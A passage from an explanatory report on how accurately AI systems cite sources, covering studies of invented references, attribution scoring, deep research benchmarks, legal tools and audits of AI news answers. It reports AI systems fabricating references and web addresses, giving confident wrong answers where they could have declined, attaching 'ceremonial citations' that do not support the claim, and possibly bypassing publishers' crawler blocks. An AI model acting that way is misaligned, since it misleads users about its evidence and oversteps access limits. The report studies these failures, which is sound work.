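When a model writes a reference from memory, errors are much more common. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, then looked for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no closely matching title. The invalid rate ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hand check of a sample of 400 references that the software had marked invalid confirmed 98% of them.

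The instructions help explain why the rates are so high. They required exactly 10, 20 or 30 "realistic and credible references" and prohibited an empty list. A model that could cite only six suitable papers would have broken the instructions by stopping at six. Xu and colleagues therefore present their figures as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate for normal use.

The models did best on older and more famous work. Among references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, when many papers came out too late to be in the training data. In language processing, the real title the models gave most often was from the paper by Lewis and colleagues that introduced RAG.

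Xu and colleagues ran their test with and without an online search setting, and the average rate was slightly higher with it, at 54.8% against 52.7%. This comparison may not reflect the effect of search, because they reached the models through an intermediary service and warn that its setting may not have activated the companies' own search tools. The headline range of 14% to 95% includes some runs that may have involved a search.

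Subtracting Rao and colleagues' 3–13% from this range would not give the benefit of search. Xu and colleagues checked titles, while Rao and colleagues checked web addresses, and a reference can pass one test and fail the other, as when a real paper comes with a broken link. The two studies also used different models and subjects, and only Xu and colleagues demanded a fixed number of references. To measure the effect of search, researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, confirm that it searched when search was on, and apply the same test to all the references.

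### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references get past both authors and reviewers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 of them from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The detection company GPTZero had found them by scanning 4,841 of the accepted papers and checking the suspicious references by hand.

| Main type of error | Number | Example |
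|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Authors, title and link all invented |
| Partly wrong details | 27 | Real co-authors, but the wrong title and journal |
| Real identifier for another work | 4 | A link that opens an unrelated paper |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | "Firstname Lastname" as the author |
| Plausible invented title | 1 | A title in the style of a real researcher's articles |

Rao and colleagues say that checking addresses would catch all five types of error. But it would miss a real identifier attached to the wrong reference, because the link opens a real page. Ansari lists this as the main error in only four references, but as a secondary error in another 29.

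Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined more than one type of error, and gives this as one reason reviewers missed them. The method largely guaranteed that result, because Ansari assigned every reference both a main and a secondary type, with no second person checking the choices. An author or a model may have copied at least one of the references from an early version of another paper, which contained the same nonexistent title.

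Invented references became much more common in papers at language-processing conferences between 2024 and 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conference series. They used software to flag references whose titles matched nothing in several databases, and searched for the flagged works by hand. They found at least one nonexistent reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The true numbers are probably higher, because the software checked only references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv.

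An invalid reference doesn't prove that an author used AI. Xu and colleagues also checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.8% and 1% of the papers had at least one invalid reference, and in 2025 the share rose to 1.6%. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a reviewing website.

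*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates such ordinary errors from AI inventions by measuring how far the share of untraceable references rose above its level before ChatGPT. The paper estimates, from 111 million references in four large collections of papers, that AI added about 147,000 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the excess was 1.9% of references on SSRN, a site for social science preprints, and between 0.2% and 0.4% in the other three collections.

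An audit published in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references in one of the same collections, the medical archive PubMed Central. It found 4,046 in 2,810 articles published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study could count. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two studies, notes that the *Lancet* audit covered only references with an identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. According to *Practical Neurology*, the auditors also estimated how many of their flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they had missed. Zhao and colleagues' method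 could instead overcount, because anything else that made references harder to trace after 2022 would raise their estimate.

Both studies show a steep rise in fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 papers at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 papers.

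Journals filter out few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references, and estimate that 85% of the invented references were still there.

These counts can't show whether the authors' AI tools had searched the web. Zhao and colleagues report that the steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed. But more researchers using chatbots without search could have produced the same rise.

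## When a real source does not support the claim

A citation can lead to a real page that doesn't contain the claim. Someone has to read the page and compare it with the sentence that cites it, which takes far more work than checking whether a link opens. They also have to decide what counts as support, because a page may confirm only half of the sentence, or give two facts from which the reader must infer the claim.

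### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". If the local newspaper reports that the city auditor has begun to look into the bus contracts, a statement that the auditor has done so passes, but "According to the newspaper, the city overpaid" fails because the article doesn't report that finding.

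A statement has to be complete before anyone can test it. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". This reply doesn't identify the person or the date, so the tester expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A Wikipedia paragraph supports the expanded sentence because it gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, although the paragraph doesn't contain the number 25.

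The test thus allows some inference, but how much is a matter of judgment. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system cites it for the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Rashkin and colleagues report moderate to high agreement among trained annotators, so even careful readers will disagree about some citations.

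By design, the standard does not measure whether the statement is true. If the newspaper is wrong about the auditor, an answer that repeats the error still meets it.

### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this standard to score whole answers in two ways:

```
citation recall    = fully supported statements / all statements that need a source
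citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations
```

Each sentence counts as one statement, and every statement about the outside world needs a source, however obvious it is. A statement counts as fully supported if its citations together support all of it. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it but none does so alone.

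Suppose the reporter's AI system writes five sentences about the bus contracts and attaches six citations.

| Statement | Citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has begun to look into the bus contracts. | Newspaper (full support) | Yes |
| The contracts cost $40 million a year and expire in 2028. | City budget (cost only); transit agency (date only) | Yes |
| Three companies run the buses. | Transit agency (full support); newspaper (no support) | Yes |
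| The auditor found that the city overpaid by 12%. | Newspaper (no support) | No |
| The city last audited the contracts in 2019. | None | No |

Three of the five statements are fully supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count as supporting: the newspaper for the first statement, the budget and the agency's page for the second, and the agency's page for the third. Precision is therefore 4/6, or 67%.

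Two studies can report very different precision for the same answer if their scoring rules differ slightly. Under a rule that each citation must fully support the statement on its own, both citations for the second statement would fail, and precision would fall to 2/6, or 33%. Splitting that statement into one claim about the cost and another about the date would prevent those failures.

A system can also raise one score in a way that lowers the other. Liu and colleagues point out that citing every page on the web for every sentence would give high recall but very low precision. They therefore also combine the two scores into one, their harmonic mean, which is 63% for the bus answer.

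Neither score accounts for how much a statement matters. The reporter asked what the auditor found, so the invented 12% is much more serious than a missing source for the 2019 audit, but each lowers recall by the same amount. Wallat and colleagues give an example of misplaced citations. A user asks how long a character named Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, and the answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months". If the sources confirm that *The Choice* is a novel, all five citations could count as correct, even though the user has no source for the length of the coma.

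### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023 and had 34 people check them. The 1,450 queries ranged from old Google searches to new Reddit questions, which the researchers submitted as soon as they appeared so that no engine could copy the replies. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

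In one answer, the engine wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet. It cited a NASA page headlined "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet", which is about a different achievement. NASA is a reliable source and the page is about Webb and an exoplanet, so a reader who only glanced at it might have accepted the citation.

Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copied text nearly always matches the source, but it may not answer the question. If the correlation compares the four engines' averages, it rests on only four points, and its exact value deserves little weight. The engines are also long out of date, and the study is now mainly useful for its method.

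### Judging support with a model

Human checking is slow and expensive, so later studies mostly use a language model as the judge. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark of this kind. It contains 3,000 questions from three datasets and uses fixed collections of 100-word passages instead of live web pages. To check whether the cited passages support each sentence, it uses a smaller model trained to recognize whether one text implies another.

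On the hardest of the three sets, "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not fully supported. On questions about Wikipedia topics, ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% when it received five passages. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, both scores fell to 26.7%, even though the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%, down from 40.4%).

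Gao and colleagues also replaced the five full passages with summaries of ten. The answers then contained slightly more of the expected facts, but recall fell to 68.9% and precision to 61.8%. This matters for deep research agents because the writing agent often works from its subagents' summaries. A summary may keep a fact but lose the details that show which document it came from. However, the ChatGPT model they tested is much older, and part of the drop may have come from choosing among ten documents instead of five.

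An automated judge's errors can distort citation scores. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presents SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions and scores how well the sources in a model's answers support those answers. Its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three US physicians 88% of the time. If it misjudged good and bad citations at the same 12% rate, a model whose citations were right 90% of the time would score only about 80%, because the system would reject many good citations and accept few bad ones, and these mistakes would make up a larger share of the apparent errors for models that cite more accurately.

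### Deep research reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests long reports on 100 tasks. Specialists in 22 fields wrote the tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge model extracts each claim, pairs it with the web address cited for it, and merges duplicates. Software then downloads the page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the claim. Citation accuracy is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over all reports, and a report without citations scores zero. In a check of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. At those rates, a system whose citations were right 90% of the time would score about 87%.

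Among the 16 systems tested in April and May 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's search models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search. The four dedicated research agents scored between 78% and 90%, so they were no more accurate than the best ordinary models with search.

Du and colleagues also count "effective citations", the average number of supported claim–source pairs per report. Google's Gemini agent averaged 111 and Perplexity's averaged 31. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) notes that such counts depend on report length and should appear with it. A high count can also come with many errors. At the measured accuracy rates, a Gemini report would contain about 25 citations that didn't support their claim, and a Perplexity report three or four.

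In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found much lower accuracy for some of the same products. They put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents and collected the answers from the products' websites. Of these questions, 168 were on controversial subjects, and specialists contributed the other 135. Using GPT-5 as the judge, they made about 80,000 comparisons, checking each statement against every source the answer listed, whether or not the statement cited it.

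| Research agent | Citation accuracy, Du and colleagues | Citation accuracy, Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% | 79% |
| Google Gemini | 81% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 90% | 58% |

The companies may have changed their agents between the spring and August 27, 2025, the date Venkit and colleagues give for their results, but such changes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The studies also asked different questions and split reports into claims differently, and their judges may have differed in strictness. In a check of 100 comparisons, the verdicts of Venkit and colleagues' judge correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

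Some of Venkit and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile. They give Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. They also report that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's agent had no support in any listed source, but that 58% of its citations were accurate. An average report had about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four citations would have been accurate, but only about one relevant statement in every six reports had any support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. Du and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide to how often these agents' citations were accurate in 2025, though neither study covers the agents of late 2026.

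### What the DRACO scores measure

*DRACO* (2026) presents a benchmark from Perplexity with 100 tasks based on real requests to the company's research agent. Specialists such as doctors, lawyers and financial analysts helped write a list of criteria for each task, about 39 on average. Roughly half the criteria concern factual accuracy, and 12% concern citations. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. A report's score is the share of available points it earns, after deductions for faults such as false claims.

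The citation criteria mainly measure whether a report cites the right primary documents, which is different from whether each citation supports its sentence. For example, a report on bus contracts could earn points for citing the auditor's report even if it attaches that citation to the wrong claim.

The paper scores citation quality separately, with results ranging from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search to 64.6% for Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Every system scored much higher for presentation, so a polished report is weak evidence of good sourcing. Google's agent, for example, got 87.1% for presentation and 51.5% for citations.

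The newest results are considerably higher. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 leads with 86.4%, followed by Claude Mythos Preview with 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 80.4%. The leaderboard has no entries for the Claude 5.1 and 5.2 models. It lists only overall scores, which are weak evidence of citation quality. If all positive criteria carried equal weight, a report that met all but the citation criteria would score about 89%, more than any system on the leaderboard scores.

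The choice of judge also affects the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's own test, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, but 58.8% when another company used a Gemini model as the judge, according to Steel.dev. *DRACO* describes the ranking of systems as stable across judges, but its figures show an exception. OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points with a Gemini model as the judge and lost to it by nine with a Claude model.

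Perplexity designed the benchmark and came first on it, which is a reason for caution. But some of the design worked against the company. Perplexity sampled requests from users who had been dissatisfied with its answers, and sent a task back for revision if its own agent scored above 90%.

### Pages that the checker cannot open

Anyone who measures support on the live web has to decide what to do with pages that don't open. Suppose a report has 100 citations and ten of the pages fail to load. The checker drops them, finds that 81 of the remaining 90 support their claims, and reports 90% support. As a share of all citations, the confirmed ones make up only 81%:

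```
confirmed share of all citations = measured support × share of pages opened
                                 = 0.90 × 0.90
                                 = 0.81
```

This counts all ten unopened pages as failures, which may be too harsh. If they all support their claims, the true figure is 91%. The most informative report would list 81 citations as confirmed, nine as rejected and ten as unchecked.

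Venkit and colleagues dropped about 15% of the web addresses because of paywalls, missing pages and similar errors. If the same share applied to the citations of OpenAI's agent, its 79% accuracy would mean that about 67% of all its citations were confirmed, and the true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 82%. Venkit and colleagues remark that users probably couldn't open these pages either. But a reader who can't open a page can't verify the claim, which is a reason to count the citation as a failure rather than leave it out. Subscribers could read many of the paywalled pages, though.

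Dropping pages the checker can't open also rewards a system for inventing addresses, which research agents have done at rates of several percent. In the bus answer, the newspaper article doesn't support the claim that the city overpaid by 12%, so that citation lowers precision. If the system had instead cited an invented address on the auditor's website, the checker would have dropped the citation, and precision would have risen from 4/6 (67%) to 4/5 (80%) even though the answer would have been worse.

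Unreadable pages can also make a system's statements look less well supported than they are. Venkit and colleagues counted a statement as unsupported if no listed source supported it, but they excluded sources they couldn't read, so a statement counted as unsupported if its only evidence was behind a paywall. A system that cites subscription journals would look worse on this measure than one that cites free websites, even if its sourcing was better.

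Du and colleagues use only two verdicts, "support" and "not support", and neither describes a page that didn't load. ALCE avoids failed page loads because its passages are stored with the questions, but this means it can't test how a system handles the live web. Developers could do better than outside researchers by saving the text the model received and checking the answer against that copy. This would also prevent errors from pages that changed between the search and the check.

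### Real cases and wrong law

Legal research is a good test of whether citations support their claims because the sources are easy to identify but difficult to summarize. A court's opinion often sets out an argument at length before rejecting it. If an AI tool mistakes that argument for the ruling, it will cite a real case for the opposite of what the court decided, even though the link works and many of the words match.

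*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Westlaw, along with GPT-4. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal queries by hand, registered the set before the test, and read the answers themselves. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a proposition. An answer therefore counted if it cited a real case for something the case didn't establish.

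Westlaw's tool answered accurately 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The hallucination rate isn't comparable with citation precision because it applies to whole answers and counts both misstatements of the law and misused sources. The tools have probably changed since 2024, but the study still shows that a tool can misstate the law even when it retrieves documents from a professional legal database.

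A lawyer would have to read the relevant part of the opinion to catch such an error. Checking that the case exists is enough to expose a fabricated one, but here it would give false reassurance.

### Correct citations that mislead

A citation can also support its claim and still give the wrong impression of where the claim came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

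- The cited document was among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

If the model misreads the newspaper article and writes that the city overpaid, the citation fails the second condition, even though the claim came from the article. If the model had already learned that three companies run the buses before it found a page supporting it, the citation fails only the third condition.

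This definition suggests two tests. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer, or at least how the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant text to another document should not move the citation. The experiments with planted words run the second test. Wallat and colleagues ran theirs on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, and planted phrases that were usually two to four tokens long.

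When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in only 12% of cases, compared with 57% for relevant but uncited documents and 55% for documents it had already cited for something else. Cohere's recommended format may have contributed to the high rates, since it has the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them.

Khan and Bhuyan later added a control that the original experiment lacked, running the same questions without the planted words. This mattered most for documents that the answer already cited elsewhere. Their model cited such a document somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words, and in every case without them, because the researchers had selected documents that the model was already citing. The high rate with the planted words is therefore not by itself evidence of unfaithful citation. When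 they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the planted words had a real effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, much smaller than the first figures suggest.

Wallat and colleagues say they looked at citations for the copied statement, so their 55% may not have this flaw, but without a control we can't be sure. The results for random documents are easier to compare. Khan and Bhuyan found an effect of 2 to 11 percentage points for these documents, close to Wallat and colleagues' 12%. In Khan and Bhuyan's control, the model almost never cited an unrelated document without the planted words.

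When a source supports a claim, a reader who checks only that claim often doesn't need to know whether the model used the source. It matters more when the source changes. Suppose the transit agency corrects its page to say that two companies run the buses. A model that relies on the page will change its answer, while one that answers from memory may repeat the old number and cite the corrected page for it. The reporter could not have foreseen this from the earlier, correct citation.

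An unfaithful citation can also make a claim look better researched than it is. The reporter may assume that the system found the number of companies on the agency's page and would have accounted for any qualification there, such as a fourth company that runs only the night buses. If the model wrote the sentence first and then searched for a page with matching words, it may not have done so. Wallat and colleagues consider this risk greatest in law and medicine, where documents are complex and even checking for support takes expertise.

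### Quoting first

One proposed fix is to have the model select a passage before it writes the claim. For the bus answer, the model would first copy "The auditor has begun to look into the bus contracts" from the newspaper article and then write a sentence based only on that quotation. It would have nothing to quote for the 12%, so a strict system would not let it state that figure. Quoting first also makes it more likely that the source shaped the sentence, whereas GopherCite wrote its claim before quoting.

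Evidence that this works is limited. Gao and colleagues tested a similar method by having ChatGPT extract relevant snippets from ten passages and write its answer from them. Compared with answers based on five full passages, recall fell from 73.6% to 65.3% and precision from 72.5% to 57.4%. In a related test with summaries, letting the model look up the full text of selected passages brought recall back to 73.4%, but precision only to 66.5%. This suggests that short extracts leave out context the model needs to cite correctly. But the model could write freely from the snippets, so the test doesn't show how well a system would do if each sentence had to be tied to one quotation.

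An exact quotation can also mislead. If the article says "The auditor will examine whether the city overpaid", software that checks only for an exact match would accept the quotation "the city overpaid". The quotation has to include the whole sentence, and sometimes the ones around it. Quoting first also makes it harder to combine sources, as with the contracts' cost and expiry date, because the model has to keep several quotations together for one claim.

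### Revising afterwards

The other approach is to let the model write a draft and then correct it. *RARR* (2022), subtitled "Researching and Revising What Language Models Say, Using Language Models", is an early example. Such a system searches for evidence on the draft's claims and, unlike a program that only adds links, edits those that don't agree with what it finds.

How much this helps depends on what the system revises. Deleting the two newspaper citations that don't support their statements in the bus answer would raise its precision from 67% to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% because the same two statements would still lack support. The answer would still claim, without a source, that the city overpaid by 12%.

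*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* shows a similar pattern for seven models when a second step refined their citations after the answer was written. Under ALCE's rules, precision rose by 9 to 28 percentage points. Recall rose by about 12 points for two older Llama models, but by less than two points for three of the others, including GPT-3.5. For models already trained to cite, precision rose by 12 to 15 points and recall hardly changed. Refining citations thus removes bad citations more reliably than it finds support for unsupported statements.

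Removing or rewriting those statements could also raise recall. But *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), which compares a newer method with RARR and others, found that most of the gains from revision were small. Revision can also introduce errors. A system that searches for evidence about overpayment might find an audit of another city's buses and wrongly change the 12% to that city's figure.

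A simpler method is to write several drafts and keep the best-supported one. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and selected the one with the highest automatic recall score. Average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% and precision from 72.5% to 81.6%, while the answers contained about as many of the expected facts as before. Some improvement was guaranteed because the same kind of score was used to select and evaluate the answers, but human raters also found the citations improved. Writing four drafts takes more computation, and the extra amount would be considerable for a long research report.

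Revising a sentence to match its source can also make the citation more faithful than adding a link after writing. If the system reads the newspaper article and changes "The auditor found that the city overpaid by 12%" to "The auditor has begun to look into the bus contracts", the article shaped the final sentence. But a sentence that the system checked and left unchanged may still have come from memory.

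None of these methods can recover the audit's actual finding while the report is behind a login. A system that revises its draft would have to delete the 12% figure and tell the reporter that it couldn't read the audit. A checker that scores only the remaining statements would give the system no credit for telling the reporter this.

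## What audits of AI news answers found

News is a demanding test for AI citations because recent events are missing from a model's training data, so the system usually has to search. Several universities and news organizations have audited how AI products answer questions about the news. Their main results range from more than 60% of answers wrong to about 95% right for the best systems. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as an error.

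### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

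The researchers checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

Broken links probably account for much of Grok 3's result. An answer that named the right article but gave the wrong address counted as partially incorrect, and Grok 3 often made up an address for an article it had identified correctly. Across its 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses also cited broken or invented addresses, while the other tools did this much less often. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page instead of the article.

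Most tools rarely indicated that they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts, used hedging language in only 15 answers and never declined. Microsoft's Copilot was the exception, declining more queries than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave a definite answer where the free versions declined.

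The 60% figure comes from asking tools to find the original article for an excerpt, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary news questions. People usually ask about an event, and several articles may answer them equally well. A tool that found a different article on the same event would fail this test even if it could have told the user what happened. The test is closer to a reporter's task of tracing an unattributed quotation. It does show how tools behave when they can't find something, because they could always have said they couldn't locate the article.

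The researchers ran each query only once, and a second run might have given different answers. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Fails Attribution Test, Misquotes News Sources* reports that identical searches produced inconsistent results in the Tow Center's earlier test of ChatGPT alone.

### Copies, blocked sites and licensing deals

News publishers often let other sites republish their articles (syndication), and some sites copy articles without permission. An AI tool may cite one of these copies instead of the original. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the ten Tribune excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one.

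This error is minor for a reader who only wants to check a claim, because the copy usually supports the claim as well as the original does. But a copy may lack later corrections, and citing it alongside the original can make one source look like two. Suppose a national news portal republishes the local newspaper's article about the bus contracts. An answer that cites both versions seems to offer independent confirmation that the auditor is looking into the contracts, although both come from the same journalist. The newspaper may also lose credit and visitors to the portal.

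Copies also let a tool cite articles from publishers that block its crawler. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to open, and the free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles. CJR suggests that Perplexity may have ignored the publisher's instructions, but acknowledges that the information could have come from references on public pages. An outside test can't determine which explanation is correct.

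Access to a publisher's site didn't guarantee a correct citation either. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, yet Copilot declined to answer more often than any other tool. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

Licensing deals had no consistent effect. *Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. Hearst's deal with OpenAI included its newspaper the *San Francisco Chronicle*, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no web address for it. Ten articles per publisher are too few to measure the effect of a particular deal.

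### Broadcasters' journalists as graders

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used questions closer to ordinary use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The study covered 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

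Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Sourcing issues included claims that the cited page didn't support, unverifiable claims about sources, and answers with no sources at all.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
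| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Without Gemini, the average rate of sourcing problems falls from 31% to about 18%. Gemini gave no link to specific content in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different organization or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

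The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's rate. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini followed it by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. If so, Gemini's rate could be considerably lower for questions without this instruction.

Many of the other assistants' errors would escape a reader who only glanced at the links. Asked in Dutch about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The six unused pages included a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the text. Perplexity also told the Georgian broadcaster GPB that GPB's site had no information about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute,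 and concluded that "according to" the site, he hadn't made one.

Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. In one answer, Perplexity quoted a British union leader as saying "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Her actual words were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", which appeared in the BBC article that Perplexity cited.

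Some answers were out of date. Several weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions in the larger set that included the broadcasters' own local questions.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so the EBU and BBC could compare the BBC's results from both rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the improvement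 was probably larger than it looks.

In its press release, EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but no later round seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Same-day questions in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy. The team, led from Stanford University, tested six chatbots from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from that day's articles on each of six BBC services: English for the US and Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, place or quotation, and had five possible answers. All six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 responses.

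The chatbots chose the right answer 88% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage, so its lead of less than one point over Grok 4 means little.

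Accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's test in April without the answer options. Grok 4's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 22. People who type questions into a chatbot don't get answer options, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often brought up English sources with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one case in which BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but a model found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12% and answered 10%. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions.

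The test setup may have widened this gap. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, where search engines may favor English pages. BBC Hindi also carries more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

### Wrong source or wrong reading?

Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The table groups their eight categories into five.

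| Cause | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 581 | 39% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 490 | 33% |
| The model misread a source, or mixed up people, dates or qualifiers | 166 | 11% |
| The answer was in an unusable format | 137 | 9% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8% |

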